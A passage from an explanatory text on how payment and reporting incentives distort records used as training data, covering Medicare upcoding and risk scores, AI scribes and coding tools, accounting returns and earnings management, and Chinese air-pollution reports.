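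Procedures are a useful comparison because the Japanese form accepts any number of them. The form included 97.5% of the X-rays and every CT scan that the reviewers found in the charts. Yamana and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of a database that had room for only ten procedures per patient. That database included none of the X-rays and 0.5% of the CT scans, presumably because staff used the ten spaces for operations and other major procedures.

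A limit on entries can also create false relationships between diseases. A patient admitted for surgery may already have heart failure, diabetes, dementia, kidney disease and chronic lung disease. If the form has room for only four of these, her doctor has to leave one out. If doctors usually leave out the lung disease, a model trained on their forms could learn that people with the other four conditions are unlikely to have it, even if they are actually more likely to. Training on more forms with the same omission would make the model more confident in this error.

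### Whether charts are a fair reference

All these comparisons assume that the chart is closer to the truth than the code. But a chart is also a record, and American doctors write theirs partly for billing. In 1995 Medicare began tying doctors' payments to what they documented, which rewarded longer notes.

In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) compared doctors' notes with what the doctors had done. Observers followed nine emergency doctors in specialist training through 180 patient visits and made audio recordings. The doctors had agreed to a study of how they took histories and examined patients, but did not know their notes would be checked for accuracy. They typically documented asking about symptoms in 14 parts of the body, such as the heart or the skin, while the recordings typically supported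 five. The researchers could confirm 38.5% of the documented symptom questions and 53.2% of the documented physical examinations.

Some of the gap comes from one stock phrase stating that all other symptoms were absent. The researchers counted it as a claim that the doctor had asked about all 14 areas. When they excluded that phrase, they could confirm 54% of the symptom entries. Observers may also have missed some quick examinations. However, three of the original twelve doctors withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose, and their notes may have been no better than the rest.

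The unsupported entries were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. When patients came in with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 5% of the documented examinations of those areas, compared with 82% of the documented ear, nose and throat examinations. A chart reviewer looking for the cause of such a patient's illness would rely mainly on the entries about the affected area, which are the more trustworthy part of the note.

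Charts also leave things out. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes a study that compared charts with audio recordings of visits. The charts recorded 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of the times doctors advised patients to stop smoking. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compares notes with transcripts of 49 visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Only 31 of the notes accurately reflected the problems that patients had raised.

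Charts are imperfect, but their errors don't necessarily make diagnosis codes look less accurate than they are. Coders work from the chart, and errors that the chart and the code share make the codes look more accurate. If a doctor writes down a disease the patient doesn't have and the coder copies it, a reviewer who trusts the note will count the code as correct. If the doctor never mentions a disease and no test reveals it, neither the chart nor the code will record it, and the reviewer will find no error.

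Reviewers' mistakes are more likely to make the codes look worse. The two reviewers in the Japanese study often disagreed at first about paralysis and kidney disease, so the low sensitivity for those conditions may partly reflect uncertainty about who had them. Campbell and colleagues judged that 45% of their 280 studies had a high risk of bias in the reference they used. The German sepsis reviewers did better, with pairs of them scoring 0.89 in a trial run before the main study, on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect. Because they used test results and treatments as well as what the doctors wrote, they found cases in charts that never mentioned sepsis.

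Flaws in the reference matter less for trends than for totals. A creatinine rule that is too strict will undercount cases every year, but it can't by itself create a trend. However, the clinical evidence can also change over time and distort the trend. In the Boston study, the number of patients who spent two days or more on a ventilator fell slightly, perhaps because doctors had begun using breathing masks for more patients instead. In the national study, the researchers left lactate out of their main trend because doctors were ordering the test more often each year. With lactate included, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year instead of 0.6%. That is a considerable error, but 3.5% is still only about a third of the 10.3% increase in the codes.

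Clinical rules, like the codes, miss patients whose sepsis went unnoticed, and chart review cannot fix this. The tests of Epic's second sepsis model had the same problem. The American and Hong Kong researchers also assumed a normal result for any test that nobody had ordered. These studies therefore measure how far the codes depart from what clinicians noticed, and the codes could depart even further from the illness itself.

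Charts are also changing as doctors adopt AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of early studies, reports that dermatologists' notes became 30 to 50 words longer with such a tool, while the part the doctors wrote themselves shrank by nearly half. Only one of the studies aimed to measure accuracy. The notes in that study scored an average of 48 out of 50, but a sample of 35 contained a few invented details. Researchers who compare codes with charts over the next decade will have to allow for changes in both.

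## How payment rules change what is recorded

In American hospitals, the use of codes for kidney failure and sepsis grew much faster than the illnesses themselves, but clinical definitions and testing habits were also changing, so it was hard to tell how much of the gap was due to payment. A cleaner test would compare records for the same people under two sets of payment rules. Medicare comes close, because it pays for diagnoses in some settings and not in others, and people move between them. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) used these moves to show that people in private Medicare plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have in the public program.

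### Where a diagnosis earns money

Medicare pays hospitals by diagnosis group, so one more code can move a stay into a group with a higher payment, as the kidney code did for the woman with pneumonia. Geruso and Layton cite Dafny (2005), who found that hospitals changed how they coded inpatient stays when Medicare changed what it paid for particular codes.

Private insurers have a different reason to collect diagnoses. In 2025, 55% of eligible Medicare beneficiaries were in Medicare Advantage, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. In this program a private insurer covers a person's care in return for a payment that depends on how ill the person appears to be. In simplified form,

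payment = base amount × risk score

where the risk score is a number that CMS computes from the person's age, sex and diagnoses from the previous year. Someone with average expected costs scores 1. Without this adjustment, insurers would lose money on sick people and have a reason to avoid them.

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His insurer receives $12,000 a year for an average patient. His raw risk score is 1.034, which CMS's standard adjustments reduce to 0.912, so the insurer gets $10,943 for him. If the insurer reviews his chart and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, it gets $12,911, or 18% more, even though his weight hasn't changed.

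Traditional Medicare, the public program, mostly pays doctors outside hospitals for procedures. A doctor who treats the man's heart failure has to list a diagnosis that supports the service, but gains nothing by adding his obesity. The program does create an incentive to record additional diagnoses for hospital stays, and *Too Sick to be True?* suggests that a newer payment system for nursing facilities may have introduced similar incentives there.

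Insurers don't write the diagnoses, so they have to influence the people who do or add codes later. Geruso and Layton describe several methods. An insurer can pay a group of doctors partly according to its patients' risk scores. It can search charts for conditions that the doctor's office left off the bill, sometimes without telling the doctor or the patient. Because only one year's diagnoses count, it can also send a nurse to the home of a member who has a known chronic disease but hasn't seen a doctor that year. Some of these codes enter the record without any treatment. KFF found that chart reviews raised the payment for one in six Medicare Advantage enrollees.

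### Separating coding from health

Comparing average scores in private plans and traditional Medicare would not measure the effect of these incentives, because different people choose each. In the years Geruso and Layton studied, private plans had the lower average score because healthier people were joining them, and this hid the extra coding.

Geruso and Layton separated differences in recording from differences in health by looking at the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever plan they had. Moving between plans doesn't change anyone's health, so the county's average should stay the same no matter who moves. If it rises as private enrollment grows, the private plans must be recording more about the same people.

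Suppose that everyone in a county would score 1.00 in traditional Medicare and 1.10 in a private plan. With 20% of people in private plans, the county's average is

0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 1.02

If the private share grows to 30%, the average becomes

0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.10 = 1.03

The average has risen by 0.01 and the private share by 0.10. Dividing one by the other gives 0.10, which is the coding gap.

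The method still works if the people who switch are unusually healthy. Suppose each of them would score 0.70 in traditional Medicare. Their departure raises traditional Medicare's average, but the county's average changes only by what the private plans add to their scores. If the plans add 0.10 to each score, the county's average again rises by 0.01. If they add 10%, it rises by 0.007, because 10% of 0.70 is 0.07. The method therefore measures the gap for the people who switched, which may differ from the gap for everyone.

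Geruso and Layton applied this method to 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011. Private enrollment grew quickly in those years, after Medicare introduced a drug benefit available only through private insurers, and it grew much faster in some counties than others. When a county's private share rose by 10 percentage points, its average score rose by 0.0064 the following year, which implies a coding gap of 6.4%. By the second year the gap was 8.7%.

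Worse health is very unlikely to have caused this increase. For a county's average score to rise by 6.4% that way, 39% of its Medicare population would have to develop diabetes. The timing also suggests that coding was the cause. Scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses, so people who leave traditional Medicare keep their old scores for a year. If coding caused the increase, the county's average should not change in the year they switch, and it didn't. Geruso and Layton also found that neither deaths nor cancer cases, which independent registries count, changed with private enrollment.

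If the insurers' incentive explains the gap, the gap should be widest where insurers have the most influence over doctors. Health maintenance organizations, the most tightly managed plans, had scores about 10% above traditional Medicare. Preferred provider organizations, which usually have looser ties to doctors, were about 7% above. The gap was smaller for private fee-for-service plans, most of which had no network of doctors and paid for procedures at Medicare's usual rates. The gap was 16% in plans owned by hospitals or doctors' groups and 6% in all other private plans.

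This pattern is good evidence that the incentive raises scores, though Geruso and Layton acknowledge that provider-owned plans might generate higher scores for other reasons. For-profit plans did not differ significantly from nonprofit ones, perhaps because both receive more money for higher scores.

### Sicker patients or fuller records

Geruso and Layton used insurance claims from Massachusetts to test the objection that people who join private plans might be getting sicker faster, even if they start out healthier. They followed people who turned 65 and entered Medicare. The sample included 10,337 who chose a private plan and 34,901 who chose traditional Medicare with a supplementary policy. Before 65, both groups had other insurance, and the gap between their average scores was stable. Afterward, the private group's scores rose by 4.7% to 5.8% more than the other group's, and the difference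 reached about 10% after three years.

The Massachusetts test covers only people in their late sixties in one state, and its traditional group excludes anyone without a supplementary policy. But its results are similar to the county study's even though it uses a different comparison, so a hidden difference in health is much less likely to explain both.

A harder objection is that traditional Medicare records too little. Its doctors have no reason to list every condition, so some of the extra codes in private plans could describe real illnesses that go unrecorded in traditional Medicare. Neither test can rule this out, because each compares one way of recording illness with another, not with patients' actual health. MedPAC lists both thorough documentation and fraud among the causes of higher coding in private plans, and says the available data are often not enough to tell them apart.

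Geruso and Layton don't think this affects their conclusion. They count any difference in scores as upcoding, whether or not the extra codes are accurate, because the taxpayer pays for them either way. Most people would call this coding intensity and use "upcoding" only for codes that exaggerate. Geruso and Layton also doubt that anyone could define a complete record. If a patient's blood sugar crosses the threshold for diabetes several times in a year, doctors could reasonably disagree about whether he had diabetes that year.

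For someone training a model to recognize disease, though, the accuracy of the extra codes matters. Private-plan records provide better labels than traditional Medicare records if those codes are right, despite the insurers' motive for adding them, and worse labels if they are wrong.

Local habits can also change a record, even when payment is the same. Song and colleagues (2010) found that, among people in traditional Medicare who moved to another part of the country, those who went to regions where doctors diagnose more acquired more diagnoses. Geruso and Layton cite the study as evidence that recorded diagnoses vary with local practice style, and they allowed for this by comparing each county with itself over time. A model trained on national data could overestimate how sick patients are in regions where doctors diagnose more.

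### How much insurers differ

Insurers inflate scores by widely different percentages, so CMS can't remove the inflation by subtracting the same percentage from every plan. The law requires CMS to reduce all private plans' scores by at least 5.9%, and it has never gone beyond the minimum. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates the inflation separately for each contract, which is the set of plans an insurer offers under one agreement with Medicare. It uses death rates to help separate coding from health, on the reasoning that a contract whose members look much sicker on paper should also have more deaths.

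The study found average inflation of 8.4% in data from 2014. Among the 20 largest contracts, inflation ranged from 1.1% to 22.2%. At those rates, a person who would score 1.00 in traditional Medicare would score 1.01 in the contract with the lowest inflation and 1.22 in the contract with the highest. Someone 10% sicker in the first contract would score 1.11 and appear healthier than the person in the second. Uneven error of this kind can reverse a model's ranking no matter how many records the model has.

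More recent data show a similar spread. A study of 193 insurers, reported in the managed-care journal AJMC (2025), found that private plans' risk scores in 2021 were 0.19 higher on average than they would have been under traditional Medicare's coding. This brought insurers an extra $33 billion, of which UnitedHealth Group received 42%. Kaiser Permanente is closely integrated with its doctors, but its scores were below the industry average, so the link between integration and heavy coding evidently has exceptions.

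MedPAC estimates that risk scores for people in private Medicare plans were about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and it projects a gap of 10% for 2026. It expects about 4% to remain after the 5.9% reduction that Medicare applies to all plans' scores, at a cost of $22 billion. This uniform cut is close to the actual coding gap for few insurers. In 2024, 16% of enrollees were in plans whose gap was smaller than the cut, and eight organizations had gaps of more than 20%.

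MedPAC adjusts for demographics and assumes that the remaining difference in scores comes from coding, not worse health. Its estimate is too high if private enrollees are sicker than other people of the same age and sex, and too low if they are healthier, as they were in Geruso and Layton's data.

The industry disputes the figure. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo from the Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that put the remaining gap at only 1.5% to 2%. The two estimates conflict less than the memo implies. KFF explains that the CMS analysis applied the new payment formula to records from 2022, before the formula existed, whereas MedPAC projected the gap that would remain in 2026 after four more years of growth in coding. Because the CMS analysis also assumed that insurers would not change their behavior, Adler, Feyman and Ippolito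 (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, think it probably overstates how much the new formula will achieve.

### Changing the formula

CMS phased in a new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment formula, known as V28, between 2024 and 2026. According to Adler and colleagues, it dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes that CMS considered especially easy for insurers to add. In *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026) calculated risk scores from 2021 data under the old and new formulas. For the same patients with the same recorded diagnoses, the new scores were 5.8% lower on average, with large differences between insurers.

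For 2027, CMS will also stop counting most diagnoses that an insurer adds from a chart review without linking them to a visit. It makes an exception for people who have switched insurers. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the change will lower payments by 1.53%. CMS still expects the underlying trend in coding to raise risk scores by 2.5%, more than offsetting the reduction.

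KFF found that only a third of the diagnoses added through chart reviews in 2022 lacked a link to a visit, and suggests that insurers may respond to the change by working harder to link such diagnoses. A dataset would then show more diagnoses attached to visits, and a model could wrongly learn that doctors had begun discussing those conditions with their patients.

Audits give insurers a reason to avoid codes they can't support. CMS takes a small sample of enrollees from each contract it audits and looks for diagnoses without adequate evidence. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* notes that the program's growth has made these audits harder, and mentions recent efforts to expand them. More audits could remove some false codes, but they would not add the real diagnoses that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out. Audits also reward insurers for better documentation, which software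 can now produce cheaply.

### AI scribes and coding tools

Hospitals and insurers used to need trained people to search charts for billable conditions, which limited how many charts they could search. AI coding tools can read every note and laboratory result, and AI scribes give those tools more text to search.

The best-designed study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), compared doctors at the University of California, San Francisco who had adopted a scribe with doctors who had not. TechTarget reports that adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (Medicare's measure of doctors' work) a week, worth $3,044 a year per doctor. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims.

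Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, which would have raised their billing even if they coded each visit as before. UCSF quotes Holmgren as saying it remains unclear how much of the gain came from extra services and how much from changes in coding. The adopters had chosen to use the scribe, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

A larger change appears in claims from six health systems that publicly adopted scribes. Doctors bill office visits at different levels, and more complex visits pay more. *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, a post on the trade blog HCC Buddy, summarizes an analysis by the data company Trilliant Health. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at high levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. Trilliant described the causes as "not clearly understood".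 The United States changed its rules for choosing a visit's level in 2021, so the scribes may account for only part of the increase.

Scribes may also be correcting records that understated doctors' work. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* quotes an analyst who thinks the increase means that doctors had been undercoding their visits, perhaps because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution for false claims. Geruso and Layton faced the same objection, and billing data alone can't settle it here either.

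One vendor advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician, according to HLTH (2026), a health industry events company. That is more than four times the gain in San Francisco, and vendors have a commercial interest in the higher figures. But the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology, found that one health system had gained $1,004 per provider a month, or about $12,000 a year (Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*).

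Insurers pay these bills, so they have an interest in showing that the extra codes are unjustified. *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, looked at a code for anemia caused by acute blood loss in women who had given birth.

| Share of maternity patients | 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia code, fast-growing hospitals | 3% | 15% |
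| Anemia code, other hospitals | 5% | 7% |
| Transfusion, fast-growing hospitals | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The code became five times as common at the first group of hospitals, while transfusions rose less there than elsewhere, so it is unlikely that many more women were losing dangerous amounts of blood. The association chose these hospitals because their codes had increased quickly, which partly explains the difference in codes between them and the other hospitals. The contrast between codes and transfusions is therefore more informative.

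It does not show that the codes were false. Many women with anemia don't need a transfusion, and a tool that checks every blood count could find mild cases that doctors used to ignore. The association also did not observe AI assigning the codes. It identified some hospitals from public announcements about AI, then found others whose billing followed the same pattern.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association has since estimated that AI-assisted coding helped add $942 million to its members' costs through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, according to a news site's account of the analysis (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*). The association says such diagnoses may rest on a single laboratory value, like the creatinine of the woman with pneumonia. The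 American Hospital Association, whose members receive the money, replied that the analysis lacks the context needed to judge the tools' effects. Companies that make the tools blame the billing system instead of AI (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

The two sides may disagree less in private. Advisory Board (2026), a health care research company, quotes the Peterson institute's director saying that investors, insurers and providers all accept that scribes raise coding intensity. Many insurers have responded by identifying doctors who bill for an unusually large number of high-level visits and paying for those visits at one level lower, which saves an average of about $50 a visit.

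### What a model learns from changing rules

Medicare's payment formula is a model trained on administrative records. CMS fits it to diagnoses and spending in traditional Medicare, then, as MedPAC points out, applies it to private plans that code diagnoses differently. For the man in KFF's example, the formula predicts 18% higher costs if his insurer reviews his chart, although he is equally ill either way. A hospital that used such a score to decide who needs extra care could choose him over a sicker patient whose insurer had reviewed their chart less thoroughly.

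Training CMS's payment formula on private plans' records would make it fit those plans better. Carlin, Feldman and Jung (2026) refitted it this way in *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data*, as a first step toward changing the payments. But combining records from different sources can mix different meanings of the same code. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record a condition only when it is severe, and those patients cost an extra $5,000 a year. A private insurer also records mild cases, which cost an extra $1,000. A model trained on equal numbers of severe and mild cases would estimate that the code adds $3,000, which is too low for the severe cases and too high for the mild ones. Including each patient's insurer in the model would separate the two meanings, but only until an insurer changes its coding or CMS changes the formula.

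A rule change is especially hard to detect when a model uses past diagnoses to predict future ones, as Delphi-2M and ReClaim do. Suppose 1,000 plan members have a code for vascular disease, and the insurer makes sure 800 of them receive it again the next year because it raises their scores. A model trained on these records learns that the code has an 80% chance of returning. CMS then stops paying for the code, the insurer stops looking for it, and only 300 members receive it. The model's prediction of 800 is obviously wrong, even though no member's vascular disease has improved.

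The following year, the inputs change too. Only 300 members start with the code, and most of them are under treatment, so perhaps 270 receive it again. A developer who retrains the model on the new records will get accurate predictions of the new codes. The problem will appear to be gone on standard tests, but the model now treats 700 people who still have the disease as if they did not. If the model predicted deaths instead of codes, the developer would be more likely to notice, because the death rate among people without the code would rise.

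## What company accounts show about the same problem

Company accounts differ from the business they describe much as medical records differ from illness, but parts of the gap are easier to see in accounts. Accounting rules are mostly arithmetic, so a small example can show how far honest accounts differ from the business. Managers also care a great deal about a few targets, such as avoiding a loss, and this visibly affects the profits companies report.

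### How honest accounts can misstate a return

The economic rate of return on an investment is the interest rate at which its cost would grow into the payments it brings in. Companies don't report this, so analysts usually use an accounting rate of return, which is a year's profit divided by the book value of the company's assets. Fisher and McGowan (1983), in *On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits*, argued that nobody can infer anything about economic returns from accounting ones.

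Suppose a machine costs 100, brings in nothing in its first year, pays 130 at the end of its second and is then worthless. Its true return r solves

100 × (1 + r)² = 130

which gives r = 14%. Under straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost evenly over a machine's life, the accountant deducts 50 in each of the two years.

One company buys a single machine every year. At the start of each year it owns a new machine with a book value of 100 and a year-old one with a book value of 50. The older machine brings in 130 and depreciation on the two is 100, so the company reports a profit of 30 on capital of 150, or 20%.

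Another company buys the same machines but increases its purchases by 50% a year, so it has 1.5 new machines for every old one. For each old machine and the 1.5 new ones together, it takes in 130 and deducts 125 in depreciation. That leaves a profit of 5 on capital of 200, or 2.5%.

| Yearly growth in purchases | Profit per old machine | Capital per old machine | Reported return |
|---|---|---|---|
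| 0% | 30 | 150 | 20% |
| 14% | 23 | 164 | 14% |
| 50% | 5 | 200 | 2.5% |

The reported return is right only when purchases grow at the same rate as the true return, a result that Fisher and McGowan prove more generally. The error comes from the depreciation rule. Accountants cut the machine's value to 50 after a year, but it is then worth 114 because it will pay 130 a year later. If they used 114 instead, both companies would report 14%.

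Nobody in this example has lied or had any reason to. In terms of R = f(X, P, I), the recording process P alone makes identical machines look excellent in one company and nearly worthless in the other. A model trained on such accounts would correctly learn that fast-growing companies report low returns. But an investor who used its predictions to judge which companies own good machines would wrongly avoid the second company.

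### How large the errors are in practice

Long and Ravenscraft, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, accept in *The Usefulness of Accounting Profit Data* (1983) that accounting and economic returns rarely match exactly, but they deny that the gap is usually large. In Fisher and McGowan's examples, the true return was 15% and the largest error was 10.9 percentage points. Fisher and McGowan had taken the 15% from a figure for the return on shareholders' equity, but their analysis concerned the return on all assets, which was 7.8%. At that rate the largest error falls to 3.9 points, which is still half of the true return.

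Fisher and McGowan also relied mainly on a depreciation method that writes off much of an asset's cost early. In a 1975 survey of 472 large manufacturers, companies used that method for about 9% of their assets and straight-line depreciation for about 80%. With straight-line depreciation and a true return of 7.8%, the largest error was 1.8 percentage points.

Long and Ravenscraft cite Stauffer's evidence from real businesses. In 1971, he estimated economic returns in nine industries where he expected the accounts to be especially misleading, for instance because companies spent heavily on research or advertising. The correlation between accounting and economic returns was 0.79, though nine industries are too few for a precise figure. Long and Ravenscraft presume that the correlation would be higher across all industries, but concede that the gap between the two returns is large in some, such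 as pharmaceuticals.

Their other argument resembles the one for training models on flawed diagnosis codes. Economists had been using accounting profits to test whether industries with few large sellers are more profitable. If errors in those profits are unrelated to the number of sellers, they make the relationship harder to detect but can't create a false one. Long and Ravenscraft checked this by repeating an analysis of about 3,000 business units with different measures of profit. When they left depreciation out of the profit figures, 5 of the 23 factors gained or lost statistical significance, but the number of sellers was not one of them.

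This answers Fisher and McGowan on averages across many companies, but it is less useful for judging a single company. Long and Ravenscraft agree that a single figure used in a court case needs to be checked individually. Errors that depend on growth, as in the machine example, are also not random, so they would distort what a model learns whenever the outcome it predicts is related to growth.

Long and Ravenscraft add that businesses spend millions of dollars on accounting data, which they would hardly do if the data were worthless. This argument is weaker, because a trader can profit from predicting what a company will report next, whether or not the report describes the business well.

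### When the rules add information

Unlike the depreciation rule, which made the record worse, other accounting rules can improve it. Suppose a toy maker spends 60 on materials and wages in November, ships the toys in December and receives 100 in February. Its bank balance falls by 60 in the first year and rises by 100 in the second. Accrual accounting records both the sale and its costs in the first year, so the accounts show a profit of 40, which better describes what happened. To report that profit, the accountant has to estimate whether the customer will pay.

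Dechow (1994), in *Accounting earnings and cash flows as measures of firm performance*, tested whether this holds for real companies, using share returns to measure performance. Her results fitted her prediction that accruals would help most over short periods, in companies whose need for working capital or investment varies a lot, and in companies that wait a long time between paying for materials and collecting from customers. She argued that in each of these cases, cash arrives or leaves at times that have little to do with how the business is doing.

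Predicting a company's future cash flow is a better test of its accounts than predicting its share price, because investors read the accounts when they set the price. Nallareddy and colleagues reported in 2020 that accruals made cash flow predictions worse. They found that this year's operating cash flow was 1.56 times as good at predicting future operating cash flow as this year's earnings, which include accruals, and that it was the better predictor in every year they studied.

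Ball and Nikolaev (2020), in *FASB was right*, traced this result to an uneven comparison. FASB, which sets US accounting standards, had asserted in 1978 that earnings are the better guide. Nallareddy and colleagues used a figure near the bottom of the income statement, after deductions that have no counterpart in operating cash flow. Depreciation, for example, lowers earnings, but companies classify the money they spend on a machine as investment, so it never enters operating cash flow. Ball and Nikolaev instead compared operating earnings with operating cash flow, and let the relationship differ between companies because accruals move income between years, not between companies. Earnings then predicted cash better one, two and three years ahead. Nallareddy and colleagues had noted in a footnote that operating income before depreciation predicted cash better than cash flow did.

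So a record made by rules and estimates can be more informative than a plain list of payments. Similarly, death rates for the New York pneumonia patients came closer to the reference once researchers required a billing code. But the advantage depends on choosing the right line of the accounts, and a model given only the bottom line would lose much of that advantage.

Accruals also add patterns of their own. US companies' earnings tend to dip in the fourth quarter, even though their operations bring in more cash than in other quarters. The dip comes from expenses, many of them estimates that accountants revise at the end of the year. According to INSEAD Knowledge, share prices fall after disappointing fourth-quarter earnings, then fully recover within about two months as investors learn from other sources that accounting estimates caused the result. A model trained on quarterly earnings could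 easily learn that business is worse in the fourth quarter, much as a model trained on hospital records could mistake a ward's routine for a pattern in the disease.

### The missing small losses

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that companies reported fewer small losses and more small profits than expected. If managers had no reason to prefer a small profit to a small loss, the two would be about equally common. Changes in earnings from one year to the next showed the same pattern, with too few small decreases and too many small increases. They concluded that companies manage their earnings, which means using the freedom that accounting rules allow, or changing how they run the business, to reach a target.

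Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, measured the gap in US accounts from 1987 to 2019. They divided each company's earnings by its market value, drew a smooth curve through the results and counted how many companies fell just below and just above zero. The gap in small losses is

(actual number − expected number) / expected number

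where the curve supplies the expected number. In 1997, for example, there were 36% fewer losses of up to 0.5% of market value than the curve implied, and 40% more profits of the same size. The next table averages their yearly figures for companies with sales above $2 million.

| Years | Small losses, compared with expected | Small profits, compared with expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | −52% | +33% |
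| 1995–2002 | −32% | +16% |
| 2003–2010 | −16% | +5% |
| 2011–2019 | −9% | +1% |

This method assumes that the companies' true profits would form a smooth curve and uses that curve as the reference, so nobody had to check the true profits with an equivalent of a chart review. It works only near a target that everyone knows about, and it cannot identify which of the companies with small profits should have reported losses.

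*Earnings Management?* (Durtschi and Easton, 2005) challenges this assumption by showing that researchers' own choices affect the shape of the curve, including which companies they select and what they divide earnings by. Suppose one company earns 2 cents a share and another loses 2 cents. Investors dislike losses, so they pay $10 for a share in the first and only $2 for a share in the second. Dividing by price gives a profit of 0.2% and a loss of 1%. Only the profit falls in the narrow band next to zero, so a gap appears just below zero even though neither company has adjusted anything.

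*The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling and sample selection*, a later study, addresses both points. It uses earnings per share, which don't depend on the share price, and compares matched pairs of companies to avoid the selection problem. Market prices probably exaggerate the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

How companies avoid small losses is less clear. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, looked for signs that managers used accruals to do it. They estimated each company's normal accruals from measures such as its sales growth and equipment, and treated the remainder as the part managers had chosen. If managers were turning small losses into small profits this way, the remainder should be high in companies with small profits and ordinary in those with small losses, but it was high in both. The gap between the number of small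 profits and small losses also persisted among companies whose chosen accruals had lowered their earnings.

The model of normal accruals explained only about 20% of the variation, so it may have missed some manipulation. Managers may also have avoided losses in other ways. For example, a company heading for a small loss in November can push its staff to sell more in December, and any resulting profit is real. The incentive then changes the activity as well as the record. This effect is easy to overlook in the simple model of a record, which treats the activity X and the incentive I as separate inputs.

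### Why the gap shrank

In *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015) found that the shortage of companies reporting small losses disappeared soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened US financial reporting after a series of scandals. The law seemed to have made company records more honest.

Chardonnens and colleagues give a less flattering explanation for part of the change. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many companies with almost no sales joined the stock market at very high prices. Their losses were small when divided by those prices, so they filled the gap just below zero without any older company changing its behavior. When the researchers removed companies with sales under $2 million, the gap shrank gradually from the 1990s on, with no sharp break in 2002. They suggest that the New York Stock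 Exchange may have played a part, because in 1995 it stopped treating profits as essential for companies that wanted to keep their listing, but they could not establish the cause.

The gap has lasted longer in quarterly accounts. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) finds that it persisted there after 2002, and attributes this to US companies not having to get their quarterly accounts audited. Quarterly reports may become rarer. According to Fortune (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed in May 2026 letting companies file interim reports every six months instead.

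The meaning of a small profit has therefore changed over time, as the meaning of hospital codes did. In accounts from 1990, a profit just above zero was a mild warning that the true result might have been a loss, but by 2015 it was a much weaker one.

### What finance chiefs say

Outsiders can't see managers' intentions in company accounts, so *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) surveyed the finance chiefs who produce those accounts. Most of its results come from 169 finance chiefs at public companies. They estimated that in any period about 20% of companies manage earnings in a way that misrepresents their performance, and that the typical amount is 10% of earnings per share. The question covered only methods that accounting rules allow, not fraud.

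They thought that 60% of this manipulation raises earnings and 40% lowers them. A company may understate a good year to have something in reserve for a bad one. If the amounts are similar in both directions, the effect on average earnings is tiny:

20% × 10% × (60% − 40%) = 0.4%

If one company in five reports profits that are off by about a tenth, an economist adding up profits across the whole market could ignore the errors, but a bank deciding whether to lend to one company could not, because it wouldn't know whether that company's profits might be too high or too low. In private Medicare plans, by contrast, the incentive pushes risk scores only upward.

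The estimates are opinions, mostly about other companies. Only 5.4% of the people invited to take the survey replied, and they may not be typical. However, the survey was anonymous, and finance chiefs have little reason to exaggerate how often their own profession misleads investors.

The executives also attributed about half of the quality of earnings to things managers don't control, such as the industry and the economy. Many said financial reporting had become largely a matter of compliance. In an earlier summary of the survey, Dichev and colleagues say that accounting standards sometimes drive a company's operating decisions, which is another way the recording process can change the activity it records.

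### Air quality in Chinese cities

The same kind of bunching appears in non-financial records. Chinese cities used to report a daily air pollution index. The central government counted a day with a score of 100 or less as a "blue-sky day", and officials had a reason to want many of them. In a 2014 study of daily readings from 2001 to 2010, Ghanem and Zhang found that about half of the cities had a suspicious break at the threshold in their reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air. The suspicious readings tended to occur on days when a false reading would have been hardest to notice.

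A model trained on those reports would probably be accurate on very clean and very dirty days. It would be least accurate just above the threshold, where a health warning begins to matter and officials had the most reason to understate the pollution.

### Fraud detectors and the cases regulators pursue

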